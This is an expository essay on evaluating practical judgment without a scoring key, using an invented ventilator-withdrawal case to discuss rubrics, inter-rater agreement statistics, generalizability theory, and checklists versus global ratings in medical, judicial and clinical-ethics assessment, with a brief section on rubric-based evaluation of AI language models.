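# Evaluating Practical Judgment Without a Scoring Key: Medicine, Courts, Clinical Ethics and AI

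## What situated judgment is, and why it has no scoring key

Situated judgment is deciding what to do in a particular case when nobody can fix in advance which considerations matter or how much each should weigh. Doctors exercise it when they choose a treatment with little evidence, judges when they run a hearing, and hospital ethicists when they advise a family that cannot agree. Institutions still have to decide who does this work well enough to be licensed, remain a judge or hold a professional certificate. The usual tool for grading complex work is a rubric, a list of criteria with points that someone writes before seeing the work. A checklist is a rubric of yes-or-no items. A rubric captures only part of situated judgment.

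### A patient on a ventilator

The following case is invented but ordinary. A man of 71 has spent three weeks on a ventilator after severe pneumonia. He cannot communicate, and his doctors disagree about whether he will ever breathe unaided. His daughter, who has the legal authority to decide for him, asks the team to stop. Four years ago, after visiting a dying friend in intensive care, he told her that he never wanted to end up on a machine. Last winter, before a minor operation, he told his own doctor that he would want every chance if something went wrong. He wrote nothing down. The hospital's ethicist has to advise the daughter and the team.

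An examiner writing a rubric for that advice before anyone has met the family could easily list some items: establish who may decide, read the medical record, and ask about earlier statements. The facts that could settle the matter are harder to list. If the friend was dying of advanced dementia, the remark about machines may have concerned years of dependence rather than a few weeks of ventilation. There may be a son abroad whom nobody has called. Patients planning their own care face the same difficulty. *Ethical and Legal Concerns Associated With Withdrawing Mechanical Circulatory Support*, a paper on devices that keep blood moving when the heart fails, covers three series of patients in which no advance directive mentioned the device keeping the patient alive.

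A single fact can also change the right answer. *The ethics of forgoing life-sustaining treatment* presents a Mr. French, 62, whom doctors cannot wean from a ventilator after heart surgery. He cannot speak either, but he has made it known that he wants the machine removed. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH) sets professional standards for such situations. Under the 2024 draft of the third edition of its *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants*, a well-informed patient with the capacity to decide may refuse any recommended treatment, whatever relatives or clinicians think. If Mr. French has that capacity, his wish largely settles the question. A rubric built around his case would misgrade advice about the man of 71.

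The examiner can instead use sensible general items, such as "explores the context of earlier statements". But the grader must then decide which context mattered and how much exploring was enough, so these items only shift the judgment from the ethicist to the grader.

A scoring key would also have to fix how much each consideration counts, but the right weight depends on the other facts of the case. When a patient cannot decide and left no instruction that fits, relatives rely on "substituted judgement" (what the patient would have chosen) or "best interests" (what would be best for the patient). In the ventilator case, substituted judgment gives one answer if the daughter's memory counts for more and another if the doctor's does. The later remark should count for a great deal if the man had changed his mind, and for almost nothing if he was being polite before a hernia repair. A defender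 of rubrics can fairly reply that anyone who decides a single case has weighed these things somehow and may as well write the weights down. But those weights may not suit the next case, and a fixed table of points cannot adjust them.

Finally, a good decision can end badly. The team might continue for two more weeks, on sound advice, and the man might die after painful complications. The advice would still have been sound given what anyone knew on the day, but reviewers who know of a bad result tend to rate the same decision lower (outcome bias). If the team stops instead and the man dies, nobody can observe what continuing would have brought, so a grader can't compare the two outcomes.

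### Aristotle and Schön

Aristotle called the ability to decide well in particular circumstances *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom. He thought circumstances vary too much for any set of rules to solve every practical problem, in medicine and navigation as much as in ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* illustrates the point with an athlete's diet. If ten pounds of food is too much for someone and two pounds too little, it does not follow that he should eat six. In a passage that the philosopher Gier quotes, Aristotle says that young people can master geometry but apparently not practical wisdom, because it deals with particulars, which people learn from experience.

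Aristotle's practically wise person reasons to a conclusion and can give the reasons, rather than relying on hunches. An examiner can therefore inspect the reasoning even where she cannot check the answer. Aristotle also held that some acts, including murder and theft, are always wrong, so a few rules hold without exception even though no set of rules covers every case.

Aristotle says that the good person settles hard cases and that others should treat that person's view as authoritative. The good person is "as it were a standard and measure", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. Modern assessors do something similar when they score candidates against a reference panel, a group of experts whose answers serve as the standard. Aristotle himself saw the weakness of this approach, noting that a student who can say only that the right medicines are the ones medical expertise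 prescribes has not yet learned medicine.

Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think, applied the argument to modern professional work. He criticised "Technical Rationality", the view that a professional applies scientific technique to reach an agreed end. In *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action*, Schön (1983) objected that professionals can apply technique only after someone has decided what the problem is. Engineers know how to build a road well, but the choice of which road to build depends on a mix of geography, money and politics, and the finished road may destroy a neighbourhood and reopen the question. Schön called deciding what the problem is "problem setting" and argued that it is not a technical problem. The ethicist in the ventilator case does it when she decides whether the dispute is about the man's lungs, his two remarks, or a daughter who has hardly slept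 for three weeks.

Schön contrasted a "high, hard ground", where research-based technique works, with a "swampy lowland" of confused situations that matter more to the people in them. A physician who recognises measles is on the high ground, unlike one whose patient has a condition that "is not in the books". Schön said that practitioners who refuse to leave the high ground stop noticing whatever falls outside their categories, or force the situation to fit their methods. Rubric writers are tempted to do the same, because it is much easier to score whether the ethicist documented a meeting than whether she understood what the daughter was asking for.

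### Three ways an answer can be missing

People who say a decision "has no right answer" may mean any of three things, and each requires a different method of scoring. All three apply to the ventilator case.

A question can have a right answer that is hard to know. Either the man's lungs can recover enough for him to breathe unaided or they cannot. If one specialist predicts that he will come off the ventilator, another predicts that he won't, and treatment continues, the outcome will show which of them was wrong. An assessor can collect many such predictions and compare them with what happened, so a scoring key exists, though it isn't available when the predictions are made.

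On other questions, several answers are defensible. ASBH gives the example of a terminally ill patient who wants life-sustaining treatment withdrawn but agrees to wait because her family is not ready. At least two courses are ethically acceptable there, so under the draft standards, consultants should be careful about recommending just one. In the ventilator case, stopping now and continuing for a limited trial may both be acceptable. Competent experts can legitimately disagree over that choice because they weigh the considerations differently. Since each weighting is defensible, marking one side wrong would measure agreement with the examiner rather than the quality of the expert's judgment.

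How much an adviser should hold back in such cases is disputed. In *Who am I to Say?*, Frush and Curlin (2026) argue that programmes should train ethics consultants to give directive counsel, recommending what is good in a given situation and steering people away from what is harmful. An ethicist who told the daughter "I think you should stop" might be doing her job well by their standard but overstepping by ASBH's. Using a rubric item such as "does not favour one acceptable option" therefore means taking a side in this professional dispute, even though the item looks neutral.

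Some answers are clearly wrong even though none is uniquely right. Examples are switching off the ventilator without anyone's consent and telling the daughter that the law forbids stopping treatment, when it does not. A rubric works well as a list of such disqualifying errors, but it cannot do much more, because advice can avoid all of them and still be mediocre.

An examiner who assumes there is one right answer when experts have defensible reasons to disagree rewards conformity, while one who treats every disagreement as defensible excuses the ethicist who misread the medical record.

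### Reliability and validity

Any score for this kind of work has to be both reliable and valid. It is reliable if the same person would get much the same score from another rater, on another day, or on another set of cases. Inter-rater reliability is how far independent raters give the same work the same score, and agreement statistics measure it. A score is valid if it supports the conclusion someone draws from it, here that a person judges well.

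A measure can be reliable without being valid. Anyone who counts the words in an ethicist's note will get the same total, but ASBH rejects note length as a measure because no evidence connects it with the quality of the consultation. When a question of situated judgment has several defensible answers, careful raters may disagree about the same advice. An institution could train them all to prefer one answer, but this would make their scores a worse measure of judgment even as it made them more reliable.

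### Three professions that do not simply grade by result

Medicine, the courts and clinical ethics all have reasons not to judge decisions by their results alone, though that would be the obvious way around these problems.

In medicine, supervisors decide whether a trainee may progress, licensing bodies decide who may practise, and specialty boards certify expertise. Medicine has also tried measuring results. In June 2013 the National Health Service in England published death rates for individual surgeons for the first time. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* recounts critics' doubts that surgeons perform particular operations often enough for poor performers to be identified reliably. American data support this doubt. Quinn and colleagues, whose study is described in the review *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance*, analysed 30 months of records on 2,724 physicians at 51 Illinois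 hospitals. Across seven outcome measures the median reliability was 0.1, which means that roughly a tenth of the variation in scores reflected real differences between surgeons. The standard formula for how reliability grows with more data implies that a surgeon at that median would need about 21 times as many cases to reach 0.7, a common minimum, which would take more than fifty years at the same rate. *Cardiac surgery report cards* also warns that publishing results may lead surgeons to avoid high-risk patients or game the reporting.

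Judges pose a different problem because the result of a case is easy to observe but is the wrong thing to measure. Somebody loses every contested case, and a judge who applies the law properly will sometimes reach an unpopular result. Appeal courts deal with legal errors, while judicial performance evaluation looks at how judges do the job. *New National Blueprint Aims to Restore Trust in the Courts* (2025), from IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver, reports that 14 US states run such evaluations. *Recommendations for Modernizing Judicial Performance Evaluation* (Kalil, 2025) lists the qualities at issue as impartiality, clear communication, legal knowledge, administrative capacity and temperament. Some states give the assessment to a commission that includes lawyers and members of the public. The findings may go to voters in a retention election, who decide whether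 a sitting judge keeps the post, to legislators, or privately to the judge as a guide to improvement. Keeping case results out of the assessment is difficult because survey respondents may mark a judge down over a ruling they disliked.

Clinical ethics consultants advise patients, families and clinicians on value conflicts in a patient's care. Their hospitals assess them, and they can also seek a voluntary certificate from a commission that operates autonomously within ASBH. ASBH's *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified (HEC-C) Examination Candidate Handbook* (2020) required candidates to have a bachelor's degree and 400 hours of recent clinical ethics experience to sit the examination. Nobody has agreed what a good result of a consultation would be, and ASBH acknowledges that the field has not yet established outcomes that are both meaningful and measurable. Whether treatment matched the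 patient's values is meaningful but hard to measure, and in the ventilator case those values are in doubt. Cost of care is easy to measure, but few people in the field regard it as the point of a consultation.

### Why the question now reaches AI

People now take medical, legal and ethical questions to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The daughter in the ventilator case could ask one before she meets the ethicist. In many evaluations of these models, experts write a rubric, and a person or another model checks each answer against its criteria. The method is easy to repeat and treats every model alike. But it has the same problems the examiner faced in the ventilator case. A fluent answer can earn points for mentioning legal authority, earlier statements and the chance of recovery, even if it weighs them badly.

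*Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also draws on Aristotle and Schön. It tested 25 language models on city planning, across four areas of knowledge and five levels of thinking from recall to evaluation. The models did better on analytical tasks than on factual recall or on judgment that requires combining many considerations. Factual questions, such as what a local regulation requires, usually have a right answer, so poor scores on them reveal little about situated judgment. Deng and colleagues also describe part of planning expertise as irreducibly human. That claim rests on planning theory, since a test of how 25 models answered can't establish what models can never do. They scored the structured tasks automatically and used a panel of experts for the open-ended ones.

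## Measuring how far raters agree

When a panel of experts scores open-ended answers, as in the city-planning test, the scores are of little use if another panel would have given very different ones. The simplest check is to have two experts rate the same work independently and count how often they match. Suppose two senior ethicists read the same 100 pieces of advice on cases like that of the man on the ventilator, and mark each one acceptable or unacceptable. If they give the same mark to 90 of them, percent agreement is 90%.

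### Subtracting chance

Some of those matches would occur even if neither ethicist had read anything. If each calls 90% of the advice acceptable and picks at random, both will say "acceptable" on 81% of the pieces (0.9 × 0.9) and "unacceptable" on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they will match on 82%. In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed kappa, which subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Here a is the observed agreement and e the agreement expected by chance. If rater A calls a share pA of the work acceptable and rater B a share pB, then

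e = pA × pB + (1 − pA) × (1 − pB)

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Because e depends on how many pieces each rater accepts, the same 90% agreement can produce very different kappas:

| | Each rater calls 90 acceptable | Each rater calls 50 acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Both say acceptable | 85 | 45 |
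| Both say unacceptable | 5 | 45 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement (a) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement (e) | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

Researchers often describe kappa values using Landis and Koch's scale, which labels agreement from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch admitted the cut-offs were arbitrary.

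Many statisticians regard the drop from 0.80 to 0.44 as a defect and call it the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* warns that it tends to appear once more than about 60% of cases fall in one category, and recommends a different coefficient, Gwet's AC1. AC1 has the same form as kappa but replaces e with

γ = 2π × (1 − π)

where π is the average share of work that the two raters call acceptable. Gwet assumed that raters guess, as if flipping a coin, only on some cases, and that a lopsided set of ratings is a sign of little guessing. AC1 is 0.88 for the lopsided example above and 0.80 for the balanced one, so it reverses kappa's order.

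Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, argue that this is backwards. When two raters accept work at the same rate, γ is the probability that they would *disagree* by chance, so for the same observed agreement, AC1 is higher when chance agreement is more likely. In their example, two raters each reject 10 of 100 pieces of work, but never the same one. The raters agree on 80% of the work, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

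The choice between kappa and AC1 can change how a result is described. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, compared the two on diagnoses of personality disorder. For one pair of raters, kappa was 0.565 and AC1 was 0.757, which moves the result from "moderate" to "substantial" on a scale that Landis and Koch designed for kappa alone. *Think Like a Doctor* (Won, Kook and Jo, 2026) provides a more extreme case. It describes a simulated patient built to test a diagnostic AI system. Three annotators checked 265 of the simulated patient's replies against its file. Only 0.75% of the replies contradicted the file, and AC1 was 0.98. But annotators who each flagged 0.75% of the replies at random would also reach about 0.98, so AC1 adds almost nothing to what the low error rate already shows.

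Kappa's drop seems less paradoxical when the ratings decide which ethicists fail, because the second rater confirms only five of the first rater's ten rejections in the lopsided example, compared with 45 of 50 in the balanced one. AC1's defenders are right, though, that a low kappa may come from a sample with few bad cases rather than from careless raters, and that kappas from samples with different mixes of good and bad cases are hard to compare. Publishing the four counts behind the coefficient lets readers see whether few bad cases or careless raters lowered kappa.

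### More raters and finer scales

Cohen's kappa fits two raters who sort work into unordered categories. Other designs need other statistics:

| Ratings | Usual statistic | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, ordered categories such as poor, fair and good | Weighted kappa | 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ chance disagreement), with a near miss counting for less than a wide one |
| Three or more raters, unordered categories | Fleiss' kappa | Kappa's formula, with a as the share of all rater pairs that match |
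| Any number of raters, any type of scale, some ratings missing | Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ chance disagreement), over whatever pairs of ratings exist |
| Numerical scores | Intraclass correlation | Variance between the people rated ÷ total variance |

An intraclass correlation of 0.4 means that 40% of the variance in scores (their average squared distance from the mean) comes from differences between the people rated. The rest comes from the raters and error.

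Kunz, von Allmen and colleagues (2019), in *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability*, used this statistic on a task that requires considerable situated judgment. Swiss psychiatrists rated how much work disability benefit claimants could still do, from 0 to 100%. For each of 30 claimants, one psychiatrist conducted an interview and three others based their ratings on the video. The intraclass correlation was 0.43. Two psychiatrists rating the same claimant differed by more than 25 percentage points in 38% of comparisons. In an earlier survey, most psychiatrists, lawyers, judges and insurers had called a gap that large unacceptable.

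Published figures can also overstate how far raters agree. In *Reframing Reliability for Writing Assessment*, O'Neill (2011) describes Cherry and Meyer's review of research on essay marking. Cherry and Meyer found at least eight ways of computing inter-rater reliability, and many researchers had not reported which one they used. Some took their figures from practice sessions rather than live scoring. Others computed the coefficient after a third reader had settled disagreements, which inflated it.

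### What extra raters buy

If one rater is too unreliable, an institution can average several. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability R of the average of k raters when a single rater has reliability r:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.4, the average of two raters' scores has a reliability of 0.57. Three raters raise it to 0.67 and six to 2.4 ÷ 3, or 0.80. Ten raise it only to 0.87, because each further rater adds less. The estimate that a typical surgeon would need 21 times as many cases for a reliable score uses the same formula. For the Swiss psychiatrists, the formula implies that about five would have to assess each claimant to reach 0.8.

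The formula assumes that raters err independently. Six ethicists who trained in the same department may share a blind spot, and averaging their ratings won't remove it. Averaging also hides legitimate disagreement. If three raters think an ethicist was right to recommend stopping treatment and three think she overstepped, the mean is a stable, middling mark that reflects none of their opinions.

### Separating the rater from the case

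The Spearman-Brown formula also treats all variation in scores, other than real differences between the people being rated, as one kind of error. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach developed, separates that error by source, so an examiner can see whether to spend extra money on raters or on cases.

Suppose a board tests candidates for ethics consultation and finds the following variances, which are invented for illustration:

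- Person, 0.30: some candidates are better than others across all cases and raters.
- Person-by-case, 0.50: a candidate does better on some cases than on others, beyond any difference in how hard the cases are for everyone.
- Person-by-rater, 0.10: particular raters favour particular candidates.
- Residual, 0.40: everything else, including plain inconsistency.

Only the first is what the board wants to measure. The generalizability coefficient, G, is its share of the variance that remains after averaging:

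G = person / (person + person-by-case ÷ number of cases + person-by-rater ÷ number of raters + residual ÷ number of ratings)

The board can collect ten ratings per candidate. If ten raters watch the candidate handle one case, G is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50 + 0.01 + 0.04), or 0.35. If the candidate handles ten cases with a different rater for each, G is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.04), or 0.75. Even an unlimited number of raters on the single case could not raise G above 0.38, because the person-by-case variance would stay at 0.50.

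The average score from ten raters on one case would still look reliable if it were checked only against a second group of ten scoring the same performances. Its reliability would be 0.80 ÷ 0.85, or 0.94. But the panel would have measured very precisely how candidates handle that one family, and learned little about how they would handle another.

The example leaves out the overall difficulty of the cases and the overall strictness of the raters. These don't affect the ranking when every candidate faces the same cases and raters, but both add error if candidates face different ones or have to reach a fixed pass mark.

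### What clinical examinations show

Medical schools have estimated these components for decades, mainly from the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. Candidates move through a series of short stations, each with its own task and often an actor playing the patient, and an examiner scores them at each one. The exam uses many stations because performance on one case only weakly predicts performance on another, a finding known as case specificity.

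Trejo-Mejía, Sánchez-Mendiola and colleagues (2016), in *Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory*, analysed the scores of 278 final-year students in Mexico City who each completed 18 stations. Consistent differences between students made up 4.8% of the variance. Variation in individual students' performance from station to station, together with residual error, made up 51%. A single station would have a reliability of about 0.09 by the formula above. The paper reports a G of 0.93 for the whole examination, but its variance components give about 0.63 under the standard formula. The lower figure is within the range of 0.51 to 0.78 that the paper cites from earlier high-stakes OSCEs.

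Each station in Mexico City had one examiner, so nobody could tell whether a low score came from a poor performance or from an examiner who disliked the student's manner. Telling these apart requires several raters to score the same performance. In *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine*, for instance, six raters scored recordings of the same 12 students at the same four stations. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) collects studies that isolated the effect of examiners, who accounted for 0.4% to 18% of the variance in scores.

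Scores from medical school interviews in Hamburg, where applicants rotate through short stations, allow the variance to be split more finely. *Cutting costs of multiple mini-interviews* attributes 12% of the 2009 variance to overall differences between applicants and 28% to differences in how an applicant did from one station to the next. Raters' general strictness accounted for only 8%. Another 48% came from raters' reactions to particular applicants, mixed with random error. An examiner can correct for a rater who is harsh to everyone by adding points back, but this would not reduce the 48%.

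The usual advice to sample many cases is well supported, though the invented example probably understates the error that raters sometimes introduce. Case specificity may also reflect real differences in skill. An ethicist might be excellent with frightened relatives but weak on guardianship law, and her scores would vary accordingly. Generalizability theory counts this variation as error because the board wants to know how good she is overall, but the variation would be useful to a hospital deciding which cases to send her.

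### Why trained raters still differ

Research on rater cognition studies what examiners notice and how they turn it into a score. In a 2014 review, *Seeing the "black box" differently*, Andrea Gingerich, Jennifer Kogan, Peter Yeates and colleagues described three views of why raters differ. The first is that raters have not learned to apply the criteria properly, so training should help. The second is that human judgment is fallible in ways that training can't fully remove. The third is that experts differ partly because they notice different things that are really there, so some of their disagreement is useful information.

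Two studies give evidence for the last view. In *Workplace-based assessment*, experienced and less experienced raters watched the same videos of doctors with patients. Nearly all of them commented on the doctor's relationship with the patient, but they differed in what else they mentioned. In their second judgment of one video, 72% of the experienced raters mentioned how the doctor managed the patient's treatment and 22% mentioned how the doctor took the history. *Exploring assessor cognition as a source of score variability* found something similar when assessors thought aloud while scoring occupational therapy students. The assessors broadly agreed on which performances were stronger, but the weighting problem from the ventilator case arose when they settled on an overall score. Some gave more weight to certain areas of competence, and others went by a general impression.

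Other differences are harder to defend. In three experiments that Yeates and colleagues review, examiners marked a trainee lower after seeing a good performance and higher after seeing a poor one. This contrast effect accounted for 24% of the variance in scores, more than the 18% due to examiners' general harshness or leniency, and it shifted pass-fail decisions on borderline candidates by 31%. Examiners don't seem to notice this effect, according to *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*.

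This effect doesn't always appear. Yeates and colleagues looked for it in a real OSCE with 113 students, where some examiners scored recorded performances mixed in with the live candidates. The standard of the preceding candidates made no detectable difference. The examiners did become stricter during the session. On a scale from 6 to 27, the same recordings averaged 19.9 points when they came early and 18.6 when they came late. The researchers suggest that the examiners may have escaped the contrast effect because they had task-specific prompts and already knew the correct diagnosis. In *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, raters made the opposite error and drifted towards the score they had just given. Because the direction of the error varies, no standard correction will work, and it is better to vary the order in which different raters see the candidates.

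Training can bring raters closer, but the Swiss disability research suggests its effect is limited. After their first study, Kunz and colleagues ran a second with 40 claimants, practice in applying the rating rules and twice the training hours. The psychiatrists also rated claimants an average of 41 days after training, compared with 404 in the first study. Pairs of psychiatrists came within 25 points of each other in 74% of comparisons, up from 62%. The typical error of a single rating, the standard error of measurement, fell from 24.6 to 19.4 points. Even the more tolerant groups in the survey would have needed it to be below 9.

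Yet the intraclass correlation barely rose, from 0.43 to 0.44. It measures the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between claimants, and the published figures imply that those differences shrank as well, from a standard deviation of about 21 points to about 17. The psychiatrists gave closer ratings but were no better at telling claimants apart. It is hard to say how much of this the training caused, because Kunz and colleagues did not assign psychiatrists to the two studies at random, and the second study reused 15 videos from the first, chosen for interview quality.

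Two more recent papers address what training should aim at. *Teaching raters to see* (2026) treats rating as a perceptual skill and argues that giving someone a rubric does not teach them to recognise the behaviour it describes. *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace* (2026) is about deciding how far to trust a trainee to work unsupervised. It separates bias from "legitimate subjectivity", the part of a personal judgment that bears on the trainee's competence. Ideally, training would remove the bias and keep the legitimate subjectivity, though the paper concedes that there is no clear line between them. An agreement coefficient can't help to distinguish them, because it rises when training removes either one.

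### Why agreement is not validity

Part of the confusion comes from the word "reliable". Ennis (1999) pointed out that in ordinary speech a reliable test is one people can trust, while test specialists mean only that it is consistent. Pursuing consistency can change what an examination measures. The College Entrance Examination Board in the United States dropped its essay examinations in 1941, officially to speed up admissions during the war. O'Neill recounts that it had also found the multiple-choice SAT far more reliable and efficient. Two people will score a multiple-choice test identically, but the test does not require candidates to write.

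Even a test that works well for one group may not support the same conclusion about another. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How psychometrics can enhance AI healthcare evaluation* (2025) argues that a doctor who passes a licensing examination will usually do well on medical tasks outside it, but an AI system with the same score may not. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, passed Japan's medical licensing examinations, and nobody disputed the scoring, but language models taking them sometimes chose options that a doctor must never choose, such as euthanasia, which is illegal in Japan.

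Low reliability, however, is usually thought to rule out validity. Trafimow (2019), in *Drawing Conclusions about Reliability Without Measuring It*, calls it a truism that reliability sets an upper limit on validity. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with any other measure cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. If a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.4, they can therefore correlate at most 0.63 with even a perfect measure of judgment.

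Pamela Moss, an educational measurement theorist, challenged this reasoning in a 1994 article, *Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?* She was thinking of work such as portfolios, where each student or teacher may submit something different. Readers of such work often disagree too much for their judgments to be used in high-stakes decisions. The usual solution is to standardise the tasks and the reading, but people can show some intellectual abilities only in unstandardised work. An institution that insists on agreement between independent readers will therefore not assess those abilities.

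Moss's alternative came from hermeneutics, the theory of interpreting texts. Readers who know the context well study all of a person's work, interpret each part in light of the whole, and then argue about it. They may change their minds, and they decide by consensus or compromise. *Theory Under Construction* (Lynne, 2004) reports Moss saying that universities already hire staff and award tenure this way. Moss wanted to keep reliability but stop treating it as a condition that every good assessment must meet.

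Robert Mislevy, another measurement theorist, replied in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?* (1994) that the answer depends on what "reliability" means. He agreed that an assessment can be valid without a good inter-rater correlation, because that index suits some problems and not others. But if reliability means that the evidence is credible enough for the conclusion drawn from it, an assessment cannot be valid without it. Someone who accepts misleading or unrepresentative evidence can reach a correct conclusion only by luck.

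This seems right. The ceiling in classical theory applies to scores, and readers who discuss a portfolio do not simply add up independent scores, so low agreement before the discussion does not make their final decision unsound. But it is still fair to test Moss's proposal by asking whether a second group, discussing the same portfolio, would reach the same decision. *Interrogating the generalizability of portfolio assessments of beginning teachers* treats the likelihood that a second, independent assessment would reverse the finding as the key practical question.

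In *Reasonable Decisions in Portfolio Assessment*, Schutz and Moss (2004) studied pairs of experienced teachers who read portfolios by new English teachers and had to agree on a score from 1 to 4, with 2 as the pass mark. Three pairs gave the same portfolio scores of 1, 3 and 4, though they cited much the same evidence and held similar views of good teaching. One pair acknowledged that most of a recorded class discussion was simple question and answer but stressed the moments when the teacher went further. Another pair noticed the same moments but treated them as exceptions. All three pairs gave a second portfolio a 1.

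Discussion within each pair therefore did not make the first teacher's result dependable. If a licence had depended on the score, one pair would have refused it and two would have granted it. Schutz and Moss conclude instead that some portfolios are more ambiguous than others, and that a good system should find the ambiguous ones and look at them again. They warn that the standard remedy for low agreement, splitting a portfolio into parts for different readers to score, would make such cases harder to detect.

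## Checklists, overall ratings and side-by-side comparison

An examiner at an OSCE station can also score a performance item by item on a checklist, or as a whole with an overall rating, which is a single score or a short form with a few broad headings. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* (2025) describes how a panel of experts draws up a checklist by agreeing which actions are essential. The paper adds that the items often don't show whether a candidate did badly because of a gap in knowledge, poor technique or faulty reasoning.

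A candidate can skip much of a checklist and still show good judgment. Even so, checklists seem safer because two examiners should agree more easily on whether a candidate asked about allergies than on whether he handled the patient well.

### Why experienced doctors can score badly

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 clinical clerks (medical students working with patients), 14 residents (doctors in specialty training) and 14 practising family physicians. Each carried out two interviews. The family physicians did best on the overall ratings and worst on the checklists.

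The usual explanation is that experience changes how a doctor gathers information. A student who isn't sure what matters asks every standard question and collects a point for each. An experienced doctor recognises a likely pattern early and asks only the few questions that would confirm it or rule it out, but a checklist gives no credit for knowing which questions to skip. Similarly, an ethicist in the ventilator case might see within minutes that the dispute depends on what the man meant last winter. If she spent the whole meeting on that, she would lose points for every routine question she didn't ask.

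Canada's specialty examinations have since moved from checklists to overall ratings. According to *Competence by Design* (2024), the new scoring rewards thoughtful answers over completeness, though rewarding completeness may suit more junior learners better.

Surgeons had already found a milder version of the same problem, in which checklists gave some information about skill but less than an expert's overall rating did. Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 surgical residents, with one to six years of training, on simulated operations at eight stations. Two surgeons marked each station. One filled in a checklist and then gave an overall rating, while the other gave only an overall rating. Checklist scores were less consistent from station to station, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of that consistency) of 0.79, compared with 0.89 and 0.85 for the two sets of ratings. Checklist scores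 accounted for 58% of the variance in residents' level of training, and adding the first surgeon's ratings raised this to 71%. Ratings from the surgeon without a checklist were no less reliable or valid than those from the surgeon with one.

### Later evidence

In 2015 Ilgen and colleagues pooled 45 studies of simulated clinical tasks, with 1,819 learners. Sherbino, in *#KeyLIMEPodcast 86*, gives their average reliabilities:

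| Consistency between | Overall ratings | Checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Items on the form | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Stations | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Raters agreed about equally well under either method, and scores from the two methods correlated at 0.76. Checklist scores were less consistent across stations, but each station usually had its own checklist, whereas a rating form can stay the same at every station. The 0.66 comes from only four studies, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.84. All but one of the 45 studies assessed technical skills, and the review excluded examinations that used actors as patients. It therefore provides little evidence about situated judgment, where the case against checklists should be strongest.

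Wood and Pugh (2019) questioned the claim that checklists miss expertise, because it rested mainly on a study by Hodges and colleagues that used two psychiatry stations. Because of case specificity, two stations are weak evidence for a general rule. Wood and Pugh retested the claim in a nine-station examination and found that, at most stations, checklists were as sensitive to a doctor's level of training as overall ratings were. The two findings may be compatible. Wood and Pugh compared residents with one another, and checklist scores might rise throughout training and fall only once a doctor has enough experience to skip steps safely.

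The design of the checklist matters too. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* (2013) tested 45 physicians on heart ultrasound with a checklist that graded each item from one to five. Both the checklist and the overall rating distinguished levels of expertise, but the checklist was more reliable. The researchers suggest that the graded items helped, since most earlier studies had used yes-or-no items. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (2014), the checklist had poor reliability. Among 144 trainees, its scores correlated at only 0.19 with the overall rating and were not significantly related to scores on a knowledge test.

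An expert's overall rating usually seems to do at least as well as a checklist, and sometimes much better. There is much less evidence for the more dramatic claim that checklists penalize experts who are being assessed.

### The halo effect

Overall ratings have their own weakness, called the halo effect. A rater's general impression of someone, good or bad, may raise or lower the scores they give on particular criteria. An examiner who admires how gently an ethicist spoke to the daughter might also credit the ethicist with explaining the law clearly, despite having hardly listened to that part.

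The halo effect can make a scoring method look better than it is. If a single impression drives the scores under every heading on a rating form, those scores will agree, so some of the 0.92 in the table above may reflect halo rather than careful measurement. The halo effect can also make two methods seem to confirm each other when one person applies both.

Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement and reliability of global rating versus checklist scores*, analysed the final examination of 36 medical students in Rwanda at 15 stations. At each station an examiner completed a checklist and then gave an overall rating of fail, borderline or pass. The students' total scores under the two methods correlated at 0.924, but at individual stations the correlation was often much weaker, in one case 0.28. Because the same examiner did both, it is hard to tell whether the two methods agreed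 independently. The software hid the checklist totals, but the examiner had just ticked the items and may have let them guide the rating. An early impression of the student may also have influenced the ticking.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the ratings distinguished between students better, because examiners gave six failing ratings, while no student failed a station on the checklist. But nobody checked independently whether those six performances deserved to fail. At two other stations, examiners gave every student the same rating, a pass, while the checklist scores still varied. All 36 students were also at the same stage of training, so the study cannot show whether either method tracks growing expertise.

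Some of what looks like a halo effect reflects real ability, since people who are good at one part of a job are often good at others. The surgical study sensibly limited the problem by having its second surgeon give a rating without filling in a checklist, so ticking boxes could not have influenced that rating.

### Comparing two pieces of work

Checklists and overall ratings both require a rater to place a performance on a scale, and raters differ in how harshly they use it. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two pieces of work and says which is better, so a harsh examiner and a lenient one can easily give the same answer.

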